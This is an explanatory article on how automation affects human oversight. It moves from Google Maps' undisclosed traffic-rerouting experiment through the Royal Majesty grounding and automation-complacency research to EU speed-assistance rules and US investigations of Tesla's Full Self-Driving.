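For example, suppose that speeds in one city seem to rise by 6% at 8 a.m., with a standard error of 3 percentage points, while effects in comparable hours average 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A simple model weights each figure by the inverse of its squared uncertainty (1/9 and 1), giving an estimate of 2.4%. Google's model produced probability distributions for the percentage changes in speed, travel time and emissions.

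The switchback design is poorly suited to detecting slow changes in behaviour. Faster roads can lead more people to drive (induced demand), and the extra traffic may eventually cancel the improvement. People are unlikely to change their habits for a benefit that comes and goes every other day. Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author, told reporters that the team deliberately made only "marginal" changes to avoid attracting many new drivers, according to unwire.hk. The precaution is reasonable, but the experiment could not show whether it would work over several years.

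### Small gains on many roads

The median speed on the targeted segments rose by about 2%, which would take a car from 50 km/h to 51. Fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. Over all the affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. These smaller figures are the better test of rerouting, since speeding up one highway doesn't help overall if the roads around it slow down by as much.

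The gains varied by city, with RedState reporting increases of 4.56% in Los Angeles and 3.3% in Atlanta, where Maps moved some drivers from Interstate 85 to Interstate 285. Michael Manville, a professor of urban planning in Los Angeles who took no part in the study, said it supported an old principle of traffic engineering that removing a few cars from an almost full main road makes a noticeable difference.

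Arora and Kreidieh estimate that rerouting could save thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year. iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* gives more than a thousand tonnes for many of the cities and describes this as a calculation of what permanent rerouting might achieve, not a measured reduction. A thousand tonnes is roughly what 200 cars emit in a year, a small amount for a large city.

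The drivers Google rerouted took about 30 seconds longer than they would have on the fastest route, according to press accounts of the paper. RedState reports two figures for the time saved, 0.69% and 0.25% of a trip, without making clear which trips each covers. Even the smaller saving would outweigh the losses if it applied to everyone else. On a 30-minute trip it comes to 4.5 seconds, which very few drivers could have noticed. Out of 100 such trips, 98 would save a total of 441 seconds, and the two rerouted trips would lose a total of 60.

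The losses may have been less evenly spread than the 2% figure suggests, because it is a share of trips, not of people. A commuter who normally crossed a targeted segment and had a good alternative could have received the slower route on every altered day. At 30 seconds per trip, the delay would add up to about half an hour over six months of morning commutes.

### The same screen with a different objective

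Arora and Kreidieh give no indication that the route looked different on an altered day. Maps still recommended a route that the driver could refuse, so both versions are at level 4 on the ten-level scale of automation. The scale does not account for the objective behind the recommendation, which had changed from the driver's own journey to a mixture of that journey and other people's.

Google had changed how it chose routes before, when it began to prefer those that used less fuel. It announced that change, the drivers themselves benefited from the fuel savings, and they could turn the preference off. Arora and Kreidieh do not mention an announcement or an opt-out setting for the rerouting experiment.

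A driver would have had trouble detecting the change. The main evidence that one route is slower than another is the app's own estimate, and a 30-second difference is easy to overlook. Schild and colleagues' explanation method might not have helped. It could have produced an accurate explanation, that Interstate 280 was chosen because of heavy traffic on Highway 101, but omitted that the 101 was still quicker.

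### Consent and who should decide

Arora and Kreidieh's account does not mention consent, an ethics review or the time that rerouted drivers lost. RedState says that Google told none of the drivers, but iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien* reports that it remained unclear whether drivers knew of the test. It adds that Google would not tell the news site SFGate whether local authorities knew.

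RedState's criticism is partisan and sometimes overstated. For example, it complains that no outside party reviewed the results while acknowledging that *Nature Cities* had the paper peer-reviewed. Its point about the data is more serious, because Google released the statistical code but kept the trip and traffic records confidential. All the authors work or have worked for Google Research, so outside researchers can examine the method but cannot recalculate the speeds.

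There is a good case for running the experiment. The delays were short, drivers could ignore the advice, and people who never use Google Maps also benefited from the faster roads. Ordinary routing also affects people without their consent, as the residents of Leonia found. Without a trial on real roads, cities and companies would have to rely on simulations, which give conflicting results.

None of this explains why Google could not have told people. Asking each driver before each diversion might have spoiled the results, because many would have refused. But since whole cities alternated, Google could have announced the trial in advance, let people opt out and kept only the dates of the altered days secret. Some people would have opted out, which would have slightly reduced the effect but made it a more realistic estimate of what an open policy could achieve. In *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas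 suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti*, the Estonian commentator Kristjan Port raises the possibility that a slightly better system lasts only while people do not notice it.

Residents as well as drivers had an interest in the outcome. In Atlanta, the altered routes moved traffic from the central highway to roads mostly on the edge of the area. Arora and Kreidieh report that these outlying roads kept up higher average speeds even with more cars, but residents nearby may care more about the number of cars. Luca Pappalardo, who led the Italian simulations, told Contropiano that wealthier people tend to live in city centres and people with lower incomes near main roads. He raised this as a plausible concern that his team had not measured, and nobody has shown that it applies to Atlanta.

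Google already gives cities a say in another traffic project, Green Light, which suggests changes to the timing of traffic lights for local engineers to accept or reject, according to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* Seattle reversed at least one change that had made traffic worse, and Manchester's engineers ignored most of the suggestions because the software had not accounted for things like bus routes and a nearby school. These refusals show the value of having someone who knows the streets approve each change, as well as what RedState presents as failures of the technology. The rerouting experiment is not publicly known to have had a similar local approval step.

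A toll would be a more open way to pursue the same goal. Drivers would see the price of using a crowded road and could decide whether the time saved was worth it, although people with less money would find it harder to pay. *Evaluating Alternative Strategies for Traffic Reduction in Los Angeles*, from the National Center for Sustainable Transportation, uses data on highway crashes and more than 19,000 commutes to estimate how much each extra trip slows other drivers and what toll would reflect that delay.

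California has chosen to study navigation apps before regulating them. An early version of a bill by Assembly member Buffy Wicks would have let cities bar the apps from directing drivers onto "slow streets", according to LegiList's *AB 2015* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 14 September 2026. It requires the state's transport department to run a pilot study in one area and report by 1 January 2029, according to El Comercio's *California pone en la mira a Google Maps, Waze y otras apps*. The department must examine whether apps move congestion onto local roads and how this affects road maintenance, safety and emergency response times. The law does not require companies to change their routes, and El Comercio's list of study topics does not include whether companies should tell drivers when the recommended route is not the quickest.

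## The grounding of the Royal Majesty, and what supervising automation does to people

Drivers in Google's experiment could check a route against little except the app's own travel times. The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had a similar problem in June 1995. They checked their position many times on the way from Bermuda to Boston, but almost always against the same faulty source. The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where they thought it was.

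The ship carried 1,509 people. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), gives a detailed account of the voyage.

### A loose cable and a silent alarm

The ship left Bermuda just after noon on 9 June. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track and used positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. At 12:52 the cable to the GPS antenna separated at its connector. Except for a brief recovery at about 13:09, the receiver had no usable satellite signal for the rest of the voyage.

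The GPS receiver switched to **dead reckoning**, which estimates a position from the last known one, using speed and heading. If a ship heads north at 14 knots for an hour, the estimate puts it 14 nautical miles further north. This estimate left out the wind and current that were pushing the Royal Majesty sideways. The NTSB calculated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, enough to carry the ship about 8 nautical miles off course in a day. The wind also pushed against the ship's tall sides. The error of 17 nautical miles in 33 and a half hours averages about half a knot, or less than 1 km/h.

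The receiver signalled the change in four ways. It chirped for one second, showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen, marked its data as invalid and closed a switch that could set off an external alarm. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, the installer had not connected an external alarm, and the autopilot did not read the invalid mark.

The last gap was between two manufacturers. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for a receiver of this kind to indicate that it was using dead reckoning, so Raytheon, which made the receiver, kept the GPS label on the data and relied on marking it invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank or unchanging positions. It knew that Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, would back up the GPS, but nobody had told the company that the receiver would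 switch to dead reckoning.

The autopilot had a safeguard of its own. It made a separate dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Suppose the ship's true position is x and the unnoticed drift has added an error e. The comparison was then

(x + e) − (x + e) = 0

because both devices used the same compass and speed readings. The real error grew to 31 km while the alarm compared two copies of it.

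Apart from the broken cable connection, the receiver and the autopilot worked as designed, and the hazard came from how they were connected. However, the NTSB found that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the invalid mark, because the company claimed compatibility with the standard that contained it. No test of a single component would have exposed the problem, but a systematic study of how the whole installation could fail probably would have.

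### Thirty-three hours of missed cues

The officers were on the loop, meaning the autopilot would keep following the track unless they intervened. On the second evening, they had several reasons to intervene.

| Time on 10 June | Cue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A buoy appeared on radar about where the chief officer expected the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | He could not see it in the glare but assumed it was the right one; it was probably another buoy, 15 nautical miles away |
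| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, on the left | The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action |
| 21:45 | The master (the captain) asked whether the next buoy had come into view | The second officer said yes, although he had not seen it |
| Just after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer again took no action |
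| 22:20 | The ship swerved | The second officer switched to manual steering |
| 22:25 | The ship ran aground | The master had ordered a hard right turn, too late |

The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers, which ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see. The radar would have shown the island if it had been set to a range of 12 nautical miles instead of 6. The depth alarm could also have warned the crew, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero.

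The officers had marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the electronic map but was not an independent check on it. They all testified that they had not noticed "DR" or "SOL" on the receiver, although they knew what the letters meant. The chief officer said he had compared the GPS with Loran-C twice that afternoon and found a difference of about a mile. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the drift, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two systems.

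Earlier GPS trouble had made the electronic map jump about and usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm, so the officers had learned to wait for that alarm instead of reading the small letters. The NTSB described this as a primary/backup inversion, in which people come to rely on a backup warning and stop checking the main indicator. After the GPS had worked well for more than three years, the officers may also have thought a second source unnecessary. Researchers call such reduced checking of a system that has usually been right **automation complacency**. The officers still did a good deal of checking, though most of it was useless, so the term does not mean they were lazy.

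According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's poor training, the bridge system's design and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. It recommended systems that compare positions from independent receivers, and alarms that continue until someone silences them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Twelve years earlier, the psychologist Bainbridge had explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this kind of supervision is difficult. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machinery and take over if it failed. Both tasks become harder as the automation improves.

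Even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but someone has to notice when the alarm isn't working. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean. The hourly positions on the Royal Majesty's chart fit this description closely.

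Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. It also requires a sense of what the process has been doing, which takes time to develop. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes early for this reason. A supervisor who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time, and probably faces an unusual situation, since something has just gone wrong. Operators who once did the work by hand can rely on their old skills for a while, but their successors may never have learned them.

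A company that installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator cannot logically expect the operator to check each decision as it is made. At most, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. A good control system may hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control, so Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously.

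Her remedies included manual control for part of each shift, simulator practice, and automatic shutdown where stopping is cheap and safe. She observed that the most successful systems might need the most operator training, because they give people the least practice in handling faults. The Royal Majesty's owner had done little of this. The second officer had three weeks of training on board, mostly during routine operation, and the company had not bought the manufacturer's simulator course. STN Atlas warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked without faults.

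### More automation, and a harder fall

The engineer Mica Endsley has studied this problem in terms of **situation awareness**, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. She argues that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information when they have to take over. Improving the software therefore makes failures rarer but can make each one harder to handle.

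In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this trade-off by combining the results of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine took on a later function, such as decision instead of analysis, or had more control over the same function. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated the correlation between the degree of automation and the results. A correlation of +1 means that the result always rose with more automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent pattern.

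| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped in normal operation and hurt after a breakdown. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall further. The correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, not how large the losses were, so −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse. The workload result was borderline.

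The trade-off looked much stronger when automation moved from analysing information to selecting or carrying out an action. In the six experiments that covered this shift, the correlations were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six seem to have measured what happened when people had to take over, which is too few to establish a general threshold. The finding is still a reason to keep people involved in choosing actions where a sudden takeover would be dangerous.

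Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of these experiments had students perform laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 used other participants, and those four showed no consistent pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation had no measurable effect on the operators' normal performance or workload, and their situation awareness improved.

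Their evidence weakens any claim that the effect is universal. It is less informative about takeovers, because only one of these five studies, with air traffic controllers, reported performance after a breakdown, and that study found no effect. *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a published reply, argues that the nuclear experiment used an unsuitable form of automation and did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' subjective ratings supported the effect. Earlier findings on driver assistance are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025).

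People who follow a satnav have usually had no training in supervising it. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) raises the same problem for generative AI, noting that researchers established the lumberjack effect with trained operators in narrow fields. It is still unclear whether the effect is weaker, stronger or different among the general public. In many of the experiments, though, the training was brief, often only enough for students to learn a laboratory task.

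### Fewer accidents overall

Automation may still prevent many more accidents than it causes. GPS gave the Royal Majesty good positions for over three years, and any groundings it prevented in that time were never investigated. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews navigating by hand run aground on 10 of every 10,000 voyages. An automatic system fails on 8 of every 10,000, and its supervisors catch half of the failures, leaving 4 groundings. The automation is worth having, but if more alert supervisors caught 7 of the 8 failures, there would be only 1 grounding.

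In this example, complacency would therefore cause three groundings, even though automation had prevented six. We can't tell from Onnasch and colleagues' results whether real figures look like this, because the experiments measured performance on particular tasks, not accident rates. The results don't refute the objection, and the benefits found in normal operation give it some support. Accident investigations do cover real accidents, but because they include only accidents, they can't show how many the equipment prevented. This limits what we can conclude from one study the NTSB cites, in which poor knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 of 100 marine casualties.

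The objection is a good argument against removing the autopilot, but the Royal Majesty could have had the same automation with its alarm connected, so that someone would hear the warning.

### GPS and spatial memory

If unused skills deteriorate, as Bainbridge argued, people who rely on GPS may become worse at finding their way. In a study published in 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used GPS more over their lives tended to have poorer spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. This correlation alone does not show that GPS use weakened their memory, because people who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS.

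The researchers also retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. Heavier users did not report turning to GPS because of a poor sense of direction. Both findings make it less likely that poor navigators simply chose GPS, but the sample was very small. The researchers also did not assign GPS use, so something else that changed in those three years could have affected both GPS use and memory.

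A more immediate effect is that drivers follow directions without learning the route. This is usually harmless, but it matters when the directions are wrong, as they were for some of the Google Maps users described earlier, because a driver who has not kept track of the surroundings has less to check the directions against.

### When someone interferes with the signal

The Royal Majesty lost its satellite signal by accident, but people also interfere with or falsify GNSS signals deliberately. **Jamming** blocks them with radio noise. The receiver can often detect this, much as the Royal Majesty's receiver detected that it had lost the signal from its antenna. **Spoofing** sends false signals that the receiver accepts as real, so it may report a wrong position and mark it as valid.

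In the GPS position equation given earlier, a delay common to all the signals changes only b, the clock error. A spoofer who delays the signals by different amounts changes the measured distances to the satellites, so the receiver calculates a different position. Someone can also pick up real signals with one antenna and rebroadcast them. All nearby receivers then tend to report that antenna's position, because the extra delay is the same for every signal.

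The autopilot alarm that failed on the Royal Majesty could catch a crude attack of this kind. If a false signal suddenly moved the GPS position by a kilometre, the gap between it and the dead-reckoning position would exceed the alarm's 200-metre limit. A gradual attack could avoid the alarm, because the autopilot restarted its dead reckoning from each GPS position it accepted. A series of small false shifts could then take the ship far off course while each gap stayed within the limit.

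In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. The maritime data company Windward attributed the accident to GPS interference, because the ship's broadcast positions had jumped implausibly. Tracking data can show where the equipment placed a ship, but not what the officers saw on the bridge or whether they compared it with radar, depth readings and landmarks. The officers could not have used Loran-C, the independent system that gave the Royal Majesty's correct position after it grounded, because it covered only certain coasts and the United States switched off its stations in 2010.

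## Cars that act on map data

The Royal Majesty's autopilot steered by whatever position it received. In a car with an ordinary satnav, the driver still steers, which limits the harm a wrong position can do. Two newer features use navigation data to control the car more directly. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compares the car's speed with the local limit and, in some cars, slows the car down. Tesla's driver assistance changes lanes, takes exits and makes turns to reach a destination the driver has typed in.

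### How a car works out the speed limit

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in new motor vehicles. The requirement applied to new types of car from July 2022 and to all new cars from 2024, according to the timetable in *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021), by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group.

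The technical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021). They allow a car to find the speed limit with a camera that reads road signs, an electronic map, signals from roadside equipment or a combination of these. A camera can read a temporary roadworks sign that no map contains, but it may miss a sign behind a lorry. A map can supply the default limit on a country road without signs if the car's GNSS receiver and map matching put the car on the right road. Any ISA system that uses satellite positioning must work with Galileo and with EGNOS, a European service that corrects satellite positions.

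To be approved, a car normally has to complete a 400 km test drive on urban roads, rural roads and motorways, partly in the dark. The software must have the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road. A system could therefore be wrong for 40 km and still pass, even though the test counts only signs that are undamaged, unobstructed and clear of fog or heavy rain. The measure also treats all errors alike, so a kilometre where the software has a limit of 110 km/h instead of 120 counts the same as one where it has 50 instead of 120.

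Manufacturers must maintain this accuracy for 14 years. They must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. Between updates, the map can show an outdated speed limit for months, and the car then depends on its camera to read the new sign.

### From a flashing light to the brakes

Manufacturers can choose between four kinds of feedback, which differ in how directly they affect the car's speed.

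| Feedback | When it starts | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then sound | Light within 1.5 seconds; sound after 3 to 6 seconds, sooner for faster cars | Sound stops after 5 seconds at most |
| Flashing light, then vibration or resistance in the accelerator pedal | The same | Pedal feedback stops after 12 seconds at most |
| Pedal resistance alone | Within 1.5 seconds | After 20 seconds at most |
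| Speed control | Within 1.5 seconds | When the car is down to the limit or the driver overrides it |

Speed control reduces engine power, and in cars and vans it may also apply the brakes. Drivers can override it by pressing the accelerator a little harder. Manufacturers are not allowed to make them press the accelerator to the floor unless they have chosen that setting. Drivers can also switch ISA off, but it turns back on the next time they start the car.

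A car that only gives a warning keeps its speed unless the driver reacts, whereas speed control slows the car unless the driver reacts, which puts the driver on the loop. Even a car with the milder pedal feedback can slow down automatically. Pedal feedback is useless when cruise control is on and the driver's foot is off the pedal, and the rules then require either a light and sound or an automatic reduction in speed.

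### A motorway mistaken for a service road

Suppose a car is doing 120 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 120, and a service road with a limit of 50 runs parallel to it, 15 metres away. The receiver's sideways error has a standard deviation of 10 metres. One reading falls 9 metres from the motorway and 6 metres from the service road. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ratio between the probabilities of this reading on the two roads is

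P(reading | service road) / P(reading | motorway) = e^[(9² − 6²) / (2 × 10²)] ≈ 1.25

The position alone therefore slightly favours the wrong road. The car's direction doesn't help, since the roads are parallel, but its recent path usually does, because a car can't cross a crash barrier. The mistake is most likely just after an exit, when the car could have taken either road.

Speed is also a clue, as few people drive at 120 on a service road. But software that relies on this will sometimes mistakenly place a reckless driver on the motorway instead of the service road, and fail to warn them. A camera can help if it has recently read a motorway sign, but it can make things worse if, from the motorway, it reads the service road's 50 sign across the barrier.

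If the software picks the service road, the car appears to be doing 240% of the limit. With a sound warning, a light flashes within 1.5 seconds, and the sound starts after 3 seconds and stops within 8. By then the car has travelled about 270 metres without changing speed. The driver can see that the warning is wrong and is only slightly annoyed, but a driver who hears many such warnings may start switching ISA off.

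Speed control is a different matter. The rules allow it to slow the car by up to 3 metres per second every second. From 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) to 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) takes

(33.3 − 13.9) / 3 ≈ 6.5 seconds

and about 150 metres. A vehicle following two seconds behind at the same speed has a gap of 67 metres. If its driver does nothing, it hits the car a little under 7 seconds after the slowing begins. If the car loses only 1 metre per second every second, the following driver has about 11.5 seconds.

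Manufacturers can make this much less likely. The deceleration in the example is the legal maximum, and the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* describes speed control as a gentle slowing that the driver can smoothly override. A designer could also make the software ignore a sudden drop in the limit from 120 to 50 until the camera confirms it. Still, the driver has to realise why the car is slowing and press the accelerator, while the driver behind knows nothing about the map. Even after an override, speed control starts again whenever the perceived limit drops, so a car whose software keeps switching between the two roads could slow down repeatedly.

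If the software makes the opposite error and places a car on the motorway when it is on the service road, it displays a limit of 120, and the driver can do 90 in a 50 zone without hearing a warning.

### Trials, and limiters that drivers cannot ignore

In a British trial that Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten reported in 2012, 79 people spent six months driving cars with a speed control system they could override. The system was on only for the middle four months. It reduced speeding during that time, but people tended to override it on the roads where it was probably most needed, and the drivers who stood to benefit most were more inclined to override it.

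More recently, New York City tested speed control on some of its own vehicles. The US transport department's Volpe Center found that the share of time these vehicles spent more than 11 mph (18 km/h) over the limit fell by 64%. City employees in monitored vehicles have more reason to obey the limit than private drivers do, so the effect on the general public would probably be smaller.

The EU rules should provide figures for ordinary drivers, because manufacturers must report how often people switch ISA off and how often they override it. The approval authorities pass combined figures to the Commission. The reports need not include how often the system got the limit wrong, so a high rate of overriding could mean either that many drivers like to speed or that the system is often wrong. ETSC has urged manufacturers to go beyond the legal minimum and prefers systems that reduce engine power.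 That preference is sensible if the limits are reliable, but the 90% pass mark alone is a weak guarantee that they are.

Some American jurisdictions now use the same technology as a penalty. The District of Columbia passed the first such law in 2024. A 2025 Virginia law lets courts order limiters, starting in July 2026, for people convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 mph (161 km/h). A Washington State law passed the same year will require them for certain drivers with suspended licences from 2029. To work as a penalty, the limiter must be hard to override, so a driver has more trouble escaping a wrong limit than in an ordinary European car. These programmes therefore need better maps, or at least an emergency override.

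### The SAE levels

ISA handles only speed. The car industry uses six levels of driving automation to describe systems that do more. The levels come from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. The standard divides up the **dynamic driving task**, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. This task does not include choosing the destination and route.

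| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises and intervenes when necessary |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
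| 4 | Performs the whole task in certain conditions and reaches a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong | Need not take over in those conditions |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a person could drive | Need not drive at all |

The levels describe who is responsible for what and are a poor guide to how well a system drives. A car that completes 99 out of 100 trips without help is at Level 2 if its manufacturer relies on the driver to notice the failure on the other trip. A clumsy shuttle that drives slowly around a car park without anyone watching can be at Level 4. Better steering alone does not move a car from Level 2 to Level 3, because the manufacturer has to take over the job of monitoring the road.

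The SAE level numbers also differ from those on the ten-level scale of automation. When an SAE Level 2 car changes lanes by itself while the driver supervises, that action ranks at about level 6 or 7 of the ten, because the car acts first and the driver can stop it.

### From a suggested lane change to a whole trip

Tesla introduced Navigate on Autopilot in October 2018. On motorways, it followed the satnav's route, suggested lane changes and took the correct exits. The driver had to confirm each lane change, usually with the indicator stalk. An update in April 2019 let drivers turn off this confirmation, after which the car changed lanes unless the driver stopped it. Drivers who did so moved from in the loop to on the loop, but the SAE level did not change.

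Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla began testing with customers in 2020, extended this to city streets, with turns, traffic lights and junctions. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name in 2024. The driver types in a destination, the navigation software chooses a route, and the car makes the turns while a cabin camera checks whether the driver is paying attention.

Version 15, which Tesla started to release in November 2026, also changes how the route is chosen. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), navigation at the start and end of a trip now uses a model trained on the routes other Teslas take, and later versions will extend this to the whole route. Google's researchers used learned route preferences in a similar way, but Google Maps users still drive the car themselves.

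The notes also describe driver monitoring that works better when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses and is less strict in the faster driving profiles. Drivers have less time to correct a mistake at higher speeds, though Tesla may have good reasons for the change, such as fewer needless warnings. Another new feature slows the car for speed cameras, and the driver can cancel this with the accelerator. If the driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there. ISA, which responds to the speed limit whether or not there is a camera, keeps an override for a much shorter time.

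### Can drivers supervise it?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined 956 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given what it allowed them to do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that added stronger warnings, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was enough.

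Those crashes fit the research on automation complacency. Later investigations of FSD raise the further problem that even an attentive driver may not have enough time to react. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Many of the 58 are unconfirmed complaints from owners.

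Eighteen complaints and one media report alleged problems at red lights. Tesla also had to report six crashes in which a car with FSD engaged entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles. In at least some of these, the car seems to have stopped properly before setting off. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Other reports described cars turning or changing lanes into oncoming traffic, sometimes with little notice.

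A driver can't veto a manoeuvre before it starts if the car gives no warning. At 60 km/h, a car travels 33 metres in the two seconds a driver may need to understand and react, which is enough to cross many junctions. NHTSA is therefore examining whether some of FSD's manoeuvres leave drivers a real chance to supervise. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reported that the agency was looking into 62 complaints by December 2025. In its defence, Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene.

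A second investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, and FSD now relies entirely on cameras. Separate software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The agency also believes gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

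On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this case to an engineering analysis. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the agency takes this step when it has enough information to suggest a defect may be real and significant. The upgrade is not a finding that the cars are defective. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

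In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked how much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility, the alert and the moment FSD disengages. If the agency's concern proves correct, some Tesla drivers had even less indication of a problem than the crew of the Royal Majesty, whose receiver showed "DR" when it lost its signal.

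Outsiders can learn little about individual crashes because Tesla keeps much of the information confidential. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, but Tesla redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further federal records with the same limitation. Such records show that the system was on but do not establish that it caused the crash.

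Tesla also has cars that nobody is supposed to supervise. In September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of how the company certified the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A month later the agency began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, three of them taken from social media. School-zone limits often apply only at certain hours, and the EU's rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA) don't require the software to take the time of day into account, because the driver is there to do it.

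### The product names and the courts

If safety depends on drivers supervising the car, it matters whether the product's name makes that clear. California's motor vehicle department accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The same year, the state passed a law that, in Land Line's words, "effectively bans" Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the names were misleading, but put a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars on hold. It dropped the suspension in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. In Europe, Tesla sells Full Self-Driving as "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

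The largest verdict so far concerns a 2019 crash in Florida. A Model S with Autopilot engaged hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility and ordered it to pay $243 million, most of it punitive damages. NTV's *Tesla, ölümlü otopilot kazası davasında uzlaşmaya gitti* (2026) reports that a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

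The case is now before a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence that the driver had been misled about Autopilot and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness (Curley, 9 November 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The two explanations are compatible, and the jury partly accepted both, assigning two-thirds of the responsibility to parties other than Tesla.

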